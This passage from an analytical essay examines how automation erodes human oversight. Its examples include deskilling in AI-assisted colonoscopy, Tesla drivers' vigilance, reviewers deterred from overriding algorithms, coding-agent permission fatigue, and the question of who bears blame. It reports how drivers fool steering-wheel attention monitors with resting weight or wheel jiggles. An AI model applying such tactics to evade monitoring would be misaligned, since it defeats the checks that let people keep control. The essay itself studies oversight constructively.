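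Even with AI on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of examinations, no better than before they started using it. Budzyń and colleagues point out that this complicates the evidence in favour of AI. A trial that compares examinations with and without AI may exaggerate the benefit if routine use has made the doctors worse at working without it.

The study has drawn several criticisms. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, so heavier workloads might explain the decline. Budzyń and colleagues had acknowledged the rise. Poland had suspended its screening programme, and the centres used the spare capacity for patients on their waiting lists, who may have differed from earlier patients. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest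 falls, as would be expected if those rates had been high partly by chance. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, and these are the adenomas most likely to matter.

In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the result but question the word "deskilling". They prefer "skill reallocation", meaning that doctors practise a task less when a tool reliably does it and turn their attention to other tasks, such as exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. They consider this harmful only if nobody preserves the abilities that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Their point is fair for medicine as a whole, but if doctors had used the freed attention well in the examinations without AI, we would not expect them to find adenomas less often. Replying to the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors described their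 work as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

A review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study. Newer results are more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before AI was introduced, while it was in use and after it was removed. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

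| Study | Doctors | When the later unaided examinations took place | Unaided detection before | Unaided detection later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced | While AI was in use on other days | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 6 experienced | After AI had gone | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 7 inexperienced | After AI had gone | 31.9% | 36.3% |

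Neither Norwegian change was statistically significant, and the inexperienced doctors' apparent gain almost disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between individual doctors, some of whom did only a few examinations in the last phase. The AI raised these doctors' rate to 39.5 per cent while it was on, but they do not seem to have learned anything lasting from it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss in Poland may have been temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped.

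This explanation fits the speed of the Polish decline. It seems more likely that the doctors searched less carefully because they had become used to a machine that marks growths for them than that people with decades of practice forgot within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without AI, and they cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when the AI was on.

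However, the Norwegian result is only moderate evidence against skill loss. AI made no significant difference among the experienced doctors even while it was on, so they may never have relied on it. The confidence interval for their later performance is also compatible with a fall of about a quarter in the odds of finding a polyp. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a Japanese study of 4,712 patients, also found no decline in examinations without AI over three years, but Pedersen and colleagues note that doctors may improve for other reasons over such a long period, which could mask a loss of skill.

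These findings don't mean that doctors should stop using the tools. According to AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, a randomised study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' facilities found that adenoma detection rose by 4 percentage points where AI was available and fell slightly elsewhere. If doctors do lose unaided skill, the loss matters mainly when the AI is off or when they have to find what the AI has missed.

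For driving, the evidence of skill loss is weaker. *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (Calvert and Zgonnikov, 2025) reports a workshop at which 11 experts from research, industry and government feared that drivers would lose critical skills as they drove less, but the workshop did not measure drivers' skills.

### The sense of responsibility

A person can know that she is responsible for a machine without feeling that its actions are hers. Psychologists call this feeling of authorship the sense of agency, and earlier research suggests that more automation often reduces it. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* warns that partial automation can erode drivers' sense of responsibility even though they remain legally accountable.

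The fullest evidence on Tesla drivers is in a Delft doctoral thesis by Suryana (2026), *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*. It draws on interviews with 103 users of Autopilot and FSD Beta, an early test version of Full Self-Driving. The interviews averaged 78 minutes, and 99 were suitable for analysis. Suryana and his co-authors compared what drivers said with Tesla's requirements that they stay alert with both hands on the wheel, be ready to correct the car, and remain responsible for it.

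Nineteen drivers explicitly accepted that they had to keep control and responsibility, and one expected to lose in court if he blamed Autopilot for a crash. No other theme about responsibility emerged, but the researchers kept only themes that at least five drivers raised, so the results would not show whether a few drivers disagreed.

Drivers gave more varied accounts of their own behavior. Thirty-nine reported driving with both hands on the wheel and 13 with one. Many said they were less attentive and less ready to intervene with Autopilot, which they trusted, than with FSD Beta, which they considered riskier. One said of Autopilot: "I'm enjoying the ride versus driving pretty much." Some drivers instead felt more alert, because they no longer had to concentrate on staying in the lane and could look further ahead. They may be right, but people are poor judges of their own alertness, and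 the study had no record of where they looked.

Suryana concludes that neither system is fully under meaningful human control, partly because drivers become less prepared to intervene as their confidence grows. The drivers meet half of the tracing condition because they know that others may rightly blame them, and most understand that the car can fail. But they may not understand how unprepared they have become, and accepting blame does not make them aware of it.

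Suryana argues, in a proposition attached to a doctoral thesis for debate at the defence, that people supervising an automated car will keep feeling responsible only if they constantly sense that something dangerous could happen. The interviews support part of this, as drivers were more vigilant where they sensed danger, such as in cities with FSD Beta, and relaxed on familiar motorways with Autopilot.

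As worded, however, the proposition goes further than the evidence. Nothing in the interviews suggests that drivers stopped considering themselves responsible when the road was quiet, although they became less ready to act. The proposition is more plausible if "feeling responsible" means feeling that it is up to me to keep the car safe at this moment. Even then, "only" is a strong word. A driver who steers by hand along an empty road presumably feels responsible for where the car goes because she is steering, even if she senses no danger. Giving the driver of an automated car more to do might have a similar effect, although her ratings of her own responsibility may not show it. In the simulator experiment, such ratings did not differ significantly between the two kinds of shared steering.

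If the proposition is true, designers also face a problem, because each safety improvement gives a driver fewer occasions to sense danger and so makes her feel less responsible. Nobody would want to make the car less safe to restore that feeling, and a car that exaggerated the danger would soon lose its driver's trust.

### When the design produces the inability

People's ability to intervene can change over time, which makes it harder to distinguish those who cannot intervene from those whom a design discourages. Suppose a driver could reliably avoid a cyclist with two seconds' warning when she bought her car, but needs four seconds after a year of supervising its automation. If she then hits a cyclist who was visible for three seconds, an investigator who tests her the following week will correctly find that she was unable to react in time. The test will not show that she lost this ability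 while supervising the car.

A test that changes only the design can miss this as well. If the driver spends an hour in a car with a lighter steering wheel, she still needs four seconds, so she fails in both cars and the result looks like a lack of ability. To detect the earlier influence, researchers would have to assign people at random to different designs for several months and then test everyone in the same car. If those who had used one design performed worse, that design would have caused at least part of their inability. Budzyń and colleagues call for a similar randomised trial in medicine, in which doctors switch between working with and without AI.

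The rule that ability should be at least as great as authority, and authority at least as great as responsibility, has the same limitation if designers apply it only once. A driver may satisfy it on her first day but not a year later, because her ability has declined while her authority and responsibility have stayed the same. To comply with the rule, designers have to check it on people who have used the system for a long time, whereas volunteers in a simulator have often used it for only minutes.

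It also matters whether a person has lost an ability or just isn't using it fully. A driver who has lost the skill of emergency steering needs practice. A doctor who can still recognise an adenoma, but searches less carefully because she is used to the AI, may search carefully again simply by working without it, as the Norwegian results suggest. The design keeps her from fully using an ability she still has.

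### Why instructions are not enough

Manufacturers usually respond by telling people to pay attention. Tesla warned FSD Beta users that the car "may do the wrong thing at the worst time" and told them not to become complacent. Such a warning helps people who do not know the system can fail, but most of the drivers interviewed did know, and those on the test track crashed despite explicit instructions.

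One reason is that people cannot stay vigilant simply by deciding to. Another is that a driver learns what to expect from the car mainly by watching it. If it deals correctly with 9,999 hazards out of 10,000, a driver who expects it to deal with the next one is reasoning sensibly from experience and is almost certainly right. To follow the instruction to stay vigilant, she must still treat every hazard as though it might be the exception, thousands of times in a row, when she will need to intervene only once.

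Drivers were more alert with FSD Beta, but the notice may not have been the reason. They also considered the system riskier, and the interviews cannot separate the effect of reading a warning from that of seeing the car make mistakes.

### Monitoring the driver

If instructions fail, a car can check whether its driver is paying attention. The simplest method detects small forces on the steering wheel, but drivers adapt to it quickly. Suryana's thesis describes one driver who rests a hand on the wheel with just enough weight for the sensor to detect, and another who waits for the prompt and then jiggles the wheel to dismiss it. It also reports that some drivers applied weight to the wheel to simulate their hands. These drivers have learned to respond to the alert, which they can do without watching the road.

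Such checks can also cause problems. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* describes a driver who forgot to nudge the wheel while listening to music or talking on the phone. The car beeped and handed control back to him because he was not paying attention. Another driver found it hard to show the car that his hands were on the wheel without accidentally switching Autopilot off. This is a serious drawback, because the car can stop steering when the driver does not intend it to.

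Resting a hand on the wheel is less likely to satisfy a camera that follows the driver's eyes. Such cameras can reduce long glances away from the road, but they can't prevent every crash. In the test-track results, 21 drivers crashed with their eyes on the object. Monitoring works best against lapses in visual attention, which it can measure, but it provides little information about whether the driver expects to have to act.

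Another approach is to change what the driver monitors for. *From Awareness to Intent* (Liu and He, 2026) tested displays that project information onto the driver's view of the road to help her anticipate what will happen next. In a simulator study of silent failures with 48 participants, the analysis suggests that such displays improve takeovers by increasing the driver's awareness of the situation. A display cannot mark a hazard that the car has failed to detect, but it may still help if it shows that the car has no plan to avoid something the driver can see herself.

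Designers can also reverse the roles, so that the person drives and the automation supervises. De Winter and his co-authors studied a car that its driver steers as usual while a camera tracks her eyes. If she is distracted, the automation takes over as a backup. The car does not indicate whether the backup is active, so that she has less opportunity to rely on it. The study compared versions of this arrangement with ordinary supervision in a simulator with 91 participants. Because the person keeps driving, she keeps practising and stays in the habit of watching the road, but she gives up most of the convenience for which people buy automation.

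### Training and practice without the automation

To counter the loss of skill, Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that doctors regularly work or train in simulation with the AI switched off, and that separate records be kept of how well they perform with and without it. The records are at least as important as the practice, because a hospital that measures only performance with AI would not notice a decline in doctors' own skill until the AI failed.

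The participants in Calvert and Zgonnikov's workshop thought driving tests were outdated because they measure how well a person controls an ordinary car, not how well she supervises an automated one. They proposed assessing drivers throughout their lives, with modular training, more use of simulators and further checks when new software changes what a car does. A single lesson when someone buys the car would not be enough if skill declines over months of use. Neither the workshop nor the letter on colonoscopy provides evidence of how much practice would be enough.

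Practice without automation also solves only part of the problem. A doctor in a scheduled session knows that no machine will mark the growths for her, so she searches carefully. This may preserve her skill, but it does not train her to search just as carefully when the AI is on but marks nothing. For that, she would have to practise with an AI that sometimes misses growths without warning. She could do this in a simulator without harming anyone, and it would give her recent experience of having to find what the AI missed, which she rarely gets when the automation is reliable.

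## How the cost of overriding discourages reviewers of automated decisions

A doctor who has practised with a fallible AI may notice its mistake and still let it stand. For doctors, officials, insurance staff, soldiers and programmers, rejecting a machine's output is often much more trouble than accepting it. Unlike the driver, a reviewer who overrides a machine at a desk is making a judgement they may later have to defend.

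### Comparing the costs

A reviewer can usually approve an automated decision with one click, but overriding it can take time and a written reason. Overriding also changes who gets the blame. A reviewer who approves a mistake can point out that the system made it too, but she has no such excuse if she wrongly overrules the system.

Suppose an official reviews a system's decisions to refuse people housing benefit. She can approve a refusal or override it and grant the benefit. This example uses invented numbers to measure each drawback for her by the minutes of extra work she would do to avoid it. Writing the reason for an override takes 10 minutes. Allowing for the chance that nobody notices the mistake, she would work 40 minutes to avoid blame for a mistaken override, but only 5 to avoid blame for approving a mistaken refusal. She also cares about the applicants, and for their sake would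 work 30 minutes to avoid approving a mistaken refusal.

| | The refusal is correct | The refusal is mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| She approves it | 0 | 5 + 30 = 35 |
| She overrides it | 10 + 40 = 50 | 10 |

One refusal looks odd to her, and she thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that it is mistaken. Her expected loss is 0.4 × 35 = 14 minutes if she approves it and 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 10 = 34 minutes if she overrides it, so she approves it. She has read the file and noticed the problem, so she is not being complacent. With these figures, she will override a refusal only if she is more than 67 per cent sure that it is mistaken.

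| Arrangement | How sure she must be before she overrides |
|---|---|
| Written reason, heavier blame for overriding | 67% |
| No written reason, heavier blame for overriding | 53% |
| Written reason, equal blame (5 minutes either way) | 37.5% |
| No written reason, equal blame | 12.5% |

In this example, blame discourages the reviewer from overriding more than paperwork does. But removing both could go too far, because she would then override some refusals that she thought were almost seven times as likely to be correct as mistaken. If a wrongful refusal does as much harm as a wrongful grant, she should override when she is more than 50 per cent sure that the refusal is mistaken. If it does twice as much harm, the threshold falls to 33 per cent. Real reviewers don't make these calculations, but they soon learn from colleagues which choice gets them into trouble.

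### Written reasons in Polish job centres

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. The program scored the answers to 24 questions. It took eight answers from existing records, and a counsellor entered the rest during an interview. About a third of people ended up in the third profile, which for most of them meant no help. Nobody could appeal, so the counsellor's power to change a profile was an important safeguard.

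Counsellors rarely changed the automated profiles of unemployed people. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, cite ministry figures showing that counsellors changed 0.58 per cent of profiles, or about one in 170. Later research puts the share below 4 per cent. Nearly half of the counsellors had changed a profile at least once, so many knew how. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. At the ministry's rate, a counsellor who profiled 234 people would have changed one or two profiles.

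Counsellors could accept the program's choice without explanation. To change it, they had to type a justification that the ministry could inspect, and the software displayed a reminder that "all the changes of profiles are registered in the system". Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska think the time this took and the prospect of ministry scrutiny were among the reasons counsellors were reluctant to make changes. Interviews averaged only 5.2 minutes in December 2014, so a justification that took five minutes to write would have nearly doubled the work on that case.

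The ministry's handbook also suggested a rather narrow use for overrides. It told counsellors they could change a profile if they sensed that a person's attitude did not match his answers. This is a reason to overrule the program when somebody seems to be gaming it, but not when a person answers honestly and his answers describe him poorly.

*When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) describes counsellors who were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to overrule it, and who sometimes worked around it instead. Homelessness was not among the 22 possible answers to a question about what made it difficult for the person to take up work, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" if she thought a homeless person's only problem was the lack of an address. Another strategy was to make sure that homeless people ended up in the third profile whatever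 the program calculated.

A workaround may help the person at the desk, but it can also harm them, as it did the homeless people in the third profile. Either way, it hides the counsellor's disagreement. The ministry receives a completed questionnaire that matches the profile, so the people who could correct the program do not learn that the list of answers lacks a common reason for unemployment.

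These figures do not isolate the effect of the written justification, since counsellors also had heavy caseloads and might have changed few profiles anyway. The program ended because of a ruling on the legal basis for processing personal data, not because of the counsellors' reluctance to override. According to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), the constitutional court ruled the law behind the program unconstitutional in 2018, and the government abandoned the program the following year.

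### Targets and discipline at UnitedHealth

Employers can make it much harder for staff to disagree with a machine by judging them on how closely they follow it. Former patients and their families accuse UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, of doing this in its Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers offer as an alternative to the public Medicare programme. The tool in dispute, nH Predict, compares a patient with a database of six million others to predict how long the patient will need care after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing home.

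The news outlet STAT investigated how naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind the tool, used these predictions. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's Denied by AI series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024), naviHealth set case managers a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 3 per cent of the length the algorithm projected, and later narrowed the margin to 1 per cent. The company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm even when employees argued that a patient needed longer.

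For a single stay of 20 days, 1 per cent is less than five hours. If the target applies to a case manager's patients taken together, she can extend one patient's stay by more than that, but she then has less extra time for the others. With 50 patients projected to stay 20 days each, she can exceed the total of 1,000 days by 10. If she gives all 10 days to one patient who has had a fall, she has none left for anyone else unless she ends another patient's stay early.

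The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated from the predictions, whether or not the patient needed more care. No court has decided whether this is true. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions and calls that claim a "faulty premise" of the suit.

The suit dates from November 2023. The judge dismissed several claims but allowed two to proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. According to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), these claims depend on whether the company kept its promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. A doctor's signature on every denial might satisfy a narrow reading of that promise. But if the doctor knew she could lose her job for disagreeing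 with the algorithm, her signature would be poor evidence that she had made up her own mind.

The order should produce better evidence, because it requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents going back to November 2017 on the evaluation, pay and discipline of its care coordinators, including medical directors who make recommendations. The order also mentions a Senate investigation which found that the company's denial rate for care after hospital more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. This fits the plaintiffs' account, but UnitedHealth took on a new subsidiary's methods along with its algorithm, so it is unclear from the rise how much the targets contributed.

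Under the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court for permission to sue on behalf of all affected patients, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

### Blame for departing from the machine

Even without a target, a reviewer may worry about having to defend an override in court. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025), mock jurors read about a radiologist sued by a patient for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer. They were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had flagged the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too.

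The jurors may have been fair, since an abnormality that software could find was probably visible, and a careful radiologist might have looked again after the warning. But juries see only some of a radiologist's overrides. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans and 95 of the flags are false alarms. A radiologist correctly dismisses all 95 but also dismisses one of the five real abnormalities. The patient whose abnormality she missed may sue, and the jury will see from the record that the AI was right, but it won't hear from the 95 patients she spared further tests.

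A radiologist who knows this has a reason to order more tests whenever the AI raises an alarm, even if she is fairly sure the alarm is false. She has much less reason to fear blame for overriding the AI in the other direction, by investigating something it marked as normal. Blame therefore discourages some kinds of disagreement much more than others. The strength of this effect in practice is uncertain, because reading a short description is very different from sitting through a trial with expert witnesses and deliberating with other jurors.

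### Speed and opacity in air defence

Air defence systems identify and track aircraft and missiles and can shoot them down. Their crews may have only seconds to make a decision, whereas a radiologist can usually take a second look. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogues the automated features of 28 air defence systems and examines failures in which crews brought down airliners or friendly military aircraft. As machines took over more of the work, operators moved from active control to passive supervision. Bode and Watts describe the remaining role as "minimal but impossibly complex". An operator may have to judge almost at once whether a complicated system has classified an aircraft correctly.

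Bode and Watts argue that meaningful human control requires more than the ability to abort an attack. The operator must also understand how the system chooses targets and where it tends to go wrong, know what is happening around her, and be able to scrutinise the system's decision rather than over-trust it. But scrutiny takes time, and a real missile gets closer while she checks. If she wrongly holds fire, people on her own side may die.

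In the fastest engagements, the operator cannot check the system's judgment, so lighter blame or less paperwork would make no difference. If she has 30 seconds and the display labels an aircraft "hostile" without showing why, she could look for signs that the system is wrong, but she has little to go on and a strong reason not to wait. Here the design discourages her, and a display that showed the aircraft's height, speed and route might make checking worthwhile. Bode and Watts treat speed, complexity and the demands on operators together as causes of meaningless control, and they warn that rigorous training is necessary but will not solve everything.

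The incidents examined in detail are all failures. They show that human supervision can fail badly, but not how often crews rightly overruled or trusted a system.

### Repeated requests from coding agents

AI coding agents can ask users for permission before changing a file or running a command. Each decision may be easy, but users face a great many of them. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent approve about nine in ten of these requests.

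Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent makes 100 requests a day, one request in 1,000 would do damage, and reading a request properly takes 30 seconds. A programmer then spends more than eight hours reading for every harmful request she catches. She saves time by approving everything if the damage would take an hour to repair, but the reading is well worth eight hours if the request would destroy a company's customer records. The two kinds of request may look much alike, so she is likely to approve the dangerous one out of habit.

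The approval figure alone is not alarming, because most requests are presumably harmless and somebody who refuses one in ten disagrees with the machine far more often than the Polish counsellors did. Approvals are also only one form of control. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that experienced users let the agent work without asking more often than new users did, but also interrupted it more often. They seem to have stopped checking every step and started intervening when something looks wrong. This is probably a better use of their attention if they notice the problem before the agent does something irreversible. Limits set in advance can reduce the risk of irreversible actions.

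### When deferring is reasonable

The obstacles described so far come from the organisation or the interface. Van den Hoven made a more radical argument about expert systems, programs that give advice based on specialist knowledge, in the 1990s, long before he and Santoni de Sio proposed the tracking and tracing conditions. His argument would apply even in an office with no targets and no unfair blame.

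An official must be able to justify her decisions. She uses a system that she has good reason to consider more reliable than herself, but she cannot examine its reasoning. When she disagrees with it, she has only her own less reliable opinion to set against its record, so she cannot justify overriding it. She therefore has to follow the system, even though the decision is officially hers.

A reviewer can be right to defer to a system even when her doubts are informative. Suppose a system recommends when to end patients' care, and 950 of its 1,000 recommendations are correct. The reviewer has a vague feeling of doubt about 40 of the 50 wrong ones, but also about 95 of the correct ones. Her doubt is informative, since it raises the chance of an error from 5 per cent to about 30 per cent. But if she overrode every recommendation she doubted, she would correct 40 errors and introduce 95, so she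 should defer if all errors do equal harm.

The argument fails if she knows something that the system does not. Perhaps a patient fell after the hospital last updated the system's records. Suppose she has a reason like this to doubt the recommendation in 10 of the 50 wrong cases and in only 10 of the 950 correct ones. When she has one, the recommendation is as likely to be wrong as right. The system's 95 per cent record covers all its patients and is a poor guide to those who have just fallen. She can also justify her decision by mentioning the fall.

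Overriding on a vague doubt does more good than harm if ending care too early is more than about 2.4 times as harmful as ending it too late, because 40 corrected errors then outweigh 95 new ones. Often she could also do something less drastic, such as asking a colleague to examine the patient, which a 30 per cent chance of error amply justifies. Van den Hoven's argument is strongest where the reviewer can only approve or override, and where her superiors accept only proof that the machine is wrong.

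Kozlovski discusses a case in which the reviewer has no such doubt. Herbert, a personnel manager, rejects an applicant called April on the recommendation of a hiring system. The system is biased against Black women, but Herbert cannot see how it reached its recommendation, and because it is accredited, he justifiably believes it is unbiased. It is therefore reasonable for him to defer. But if every manager who uses the system reasons this way, none of them will discover the bias. A single rejection would seldom reveal it, so somebody has to compare the results for many applicants. Herbert's trust is well founded only if the system's accreditors did this properly and continue to do so.

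### What a low override rate means

If deferring is often reasonable, a low override rate may be a good sign, because people who rarely overrule an excellent system are doing their job well. But people who have given up also rarely overrule the system, so the rate alone is not enough to tell the two groups apart. Two invented systems illustrate this.

| | Accurate system, effective reviewers | Poor system, discouraged reviewers |
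|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Mistaken decisions | 5 | 100 |
| Mistaken decisions that reviewers override | 5 | 5 |
| Override rate | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Override rate on mistaken decisions | 100% | 5% |
| Mistakes that remain | 0 | 95 |

To tell them apart, an organisation needs the override rates for decisions it knows to be mistaken and for decisions it knows to be correct. It needs the second rate because reviewers who overruled everything would catch every mistake. It can get both rates by having independent experts decide a random sample of cases again without seeing the system's answer, or by planting mistaken outputs among the real ones and withdrawing them before they affect anybody.

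Error rates are easier to estimate from appeals, but the estimates are misleading. The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that nH Predict has a 90 per cent error rate, on the grounds that over 90 per cent of denials are reversed when patients challenge them. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so this share does not apply to denials in general. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, gives figures for requests for advance approval of treatment across all Medicare Advantage insurers in 2023. Patients appealed about 12 per cent of denials and won more than 80 per cent of those appeals. Out of every 100 denials, about 10 were overturned on appeal and about 2 were upheld. Patients did not appeal the other 88, so the true share of wrong denials could be anywhere from about 10 to 98 per cent.

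A system's accuracy record can also mislead if people follow the system closely. If staff must keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length, the predictions will look almost perfectly accurate because staff make them come true. If a patient needed 30 days but left after the predicted 20, the prediction would count as correct. To test the predictions, one would need to know how patients fared after they left, or how long similar patients stayed when staff did not have to follow the predictions.

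In Poland, it is unclear what would have counted as a mistaken profile, because the ministry had adjusted the scoring formula to put set shares of unemployed people into each profile and had not based it on a statistical analysis of their needs. According to GISWatch, an official evaluation found that 44 per cent of job centre staff considered the program useless in their everyday work. They may have thought its profiles were wrong, or that it only confirmed what they already knew. The workarounds are better evidence of disagreement, because staff did not need to steer the program towards a result it would have produced anyway.

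A low override rate on known mistakes does not prove that the burden of overriding deters reviewers, since they may not have noticed the mistakes. Asking them to record their own judgement before they see the system's output would show which mistakes they could recognise unaided. Some would then change their minds for good reasons, such as learning that the system had used a fact they had missed. To isolate the effect of the burden, the organisation could randomly assign reviewers either to write a reason only when they override or to write one for every decision. If the second group overrode more of the known mistakes but no more of the correct decisions, the extra paperwork had been discouraging justified disagreement.

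## Who is responsible when the design discouraged intervention

When an automated system harms someone and its supervisor could have intervened, people tend to blame the supervisor, even if they recognise that the automation made the supervisor's job harder. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) recruited 250 licensed drivers online and gave each one of five versions of a story. A driver, Robyn, supervises a car that has driven without trouble for a long time. The car meets a situation it cannot handle and asks Robyn to take over immediately, but Robyn fails to, and the car crashes. In one version Robyn was watching the road. In the others Robyn's attention had lapsed, briefly or for longer, either because Robyn chose to use the entertainment system or because Robyn's mind had wandered.

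Participants used 100-point scales to rate Robyn's awareness, Robyn's ability to take control, and how responsible Robyn, the car and the manufacturer each were. Twelve participants failed attention checks, which left 238. They held Robyn, the driver, most responsible. In the researchers' model, the manufacturer's responsibility rating was about 56 points lower than Robyn's, and the car's was about 65 points lower.

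Participants understood that a distracted driver was less able to take over, but this hardly affected how much they blamed her. Each one-point drop in the driver's perceived ability reduced her responsibility by an estimated 0.07 points, which is not significantly different from zero. At that rate, a driver who seemed 50 points less able would get about 3.5 points less blame, or 11.5 points less at the upper end of the 99 per cent confidence interval. Participants did not shift blame to the manufacturer either.

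Beckers and colleagues consider this unreasonable, because responsibility should not exceed ability. Their criticism is weaker when the driver decides to read the news for several minutes, because she has reduced her own ability and her responsibility can be traced to that decision, as Dan's can to his drinking. It is stronger when the driver's mind wanders, since people don't usually decide to daydream, yet participants blamed her about as much. Many participants argued that the driver had chosen to use such a car and should have known what it required of her. But 137 of the 250 had never driven with partial automation and another 64 rarely did, so most had little experience of how hard it is to supervise.

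None of the five versions describes a driver who could easily have intervened but had learned not to. However, Beckers and colleagues cite studies in which people shifted blame to the vehicle or its manufacturer when the driver had no way to override the vehicle. If this is right, a manufacturer may be blamed less when a car has a steering wheel that drivers seldom dare to use than when it has no steering wheel.

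### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system can take the blame for its failure, despite having had only limited control over it. She calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. Blaming the nearest human protects the system's reputation and the people who built it.

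One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Many accounts blamed the operators, although the control panel had misled them. An indicator light showed only whether the plant had signalled a relief valve to close, and the valve had stuck open. The Tempe crash also fits the description, since prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment.

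The term describes who gets blamed, but it does not settle how much blame that person deserves. The driver who has learned to leave the wheel alone is a harder case than the operators at Three Mile Island, because nothing misled her about the cyclist and she had time to steer around him. She deserves some of the blame, and how much depends on what she and the car's designers each owed the cyclist.

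### The duty to check and the duty to allow checking

Van den Hoven described these duties for pilots, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend his account to automated systems in general. In an emergency, a pilot has a duty to avoid a collision. Before he flies, he also has a duty to find out whether his equipment will let him do so, or to have somebody inspect it for him. Van den Hoven calls this a "meta-task" responsibility because it is a task about the pilot's other tasks. If the pilot could have checked but did not, he may be responsible for a collision that he could no longer avoid when it happened.

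Suppose, as an invented example, that an aircraft's collision avoidance system gives way to the pilot only after he has held down a switch for four seconds. He sees that the other plane's pilot has overridden his own system, so it is no longer safe to defer to the machine, but he has only three seconds left. Who is responsible depends on what happened before take-off:

- If he skipped the briefing that explained the delay, his responsibility traces back to that choice.
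- If he checked properly but the manual gave the delay as one second, responsibility traces to the people who wrote or approved the manual.
- If he knew about the delay and flew anyway, he took the risk knowingly. An airline that would have punished him for refusing to fly shares the blame.

The engineers, inspectors and mechanics that users rely on have what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call a second-order responsibility to make sure users can meet their own responsibilities. For designers, this includes not making it impossible or unduly difficult for users to check the system.

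The driver can learn some of what she needs to know on a test drive, such as that the wheel resists when she turns it and that lane centring stays off afterwards. But she can't learn that in a month she will have stopped correcting the car. The manufacturer is better placed to find this out, because it could record how often thousands of owners steer against the automation in their first week and in their tenth. If they intervene much less while the automation makes as many mistakes as before, the manufacturer has evidence that no individual driver could collect. Its duty to make checking possible plausibly includes telling drivers about that evidence.

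Disclosure alone would not be enough. Suppose the manufacturer displays a clear notice that most owners correct the car half as often after a month. The notice makes checking easy, so the manufacturer has met the duty as the 2018 paper states it. But the notice may not change what drivers do, and the cyclist never agreed to the risk. The manufacturer also has a duty to him to make intervening reasonably easy.

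The comparison with pilots is less favourable to the driver in another respect. A pilot who distrusts his equipment may have to cancel a flight, but the driver can leave lane centring off and steer the car herself. Once she knows about her habit, she can easily meet her duty. An insurance case manager has no such easy alternative if she could lose her job for departing from an algorithm's predictions, as the plaintiffs allege happened at UnitedHealth.

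### Full, shared and excused responsibility

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, describe three ways people can escape blame, and distinguishing them helps in deciding whether discouragement reduces someone's blame. A person has a justification if a stronger obligation overrides the one she broke, as when she breaks a promise to help a friend move because her mother needs urgent care. She has an excuse if something about the situation removes the blame, such as coercion or ignorance that was not her fault. She is exempt if she lacks the general capacity to respond to moral reasons, as a young child does.

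The discouraged driver is a competent adult, so she is not exempt from responsibility, and avoiding a jolt and an alarm does not justify endangering a cyclist. She may still have an excuse, depending on what she knew and how hard it was to do better.

| Situation | The driver | The designers |
|---|---|---|
| She sees that the car will hit a cyclist and does nothing, to avoid the jolt | Fully responsible | Also responsible if they should have known that the wheel deters people |
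| She has a slight doubt, like hundreds before it that came to nothing, and lets it pass | Partly excused | Responsible for making each correction so troublesome |
| Software updates have gradually stiffened the wheel, and she has not noticed that she intervenes less | Largely excused | Mainly responsible, especially if they knew the effect |
| She has noticed her habit but keeps using lane centring | Responsible for taking the risk | Still responsible to the cyclist |

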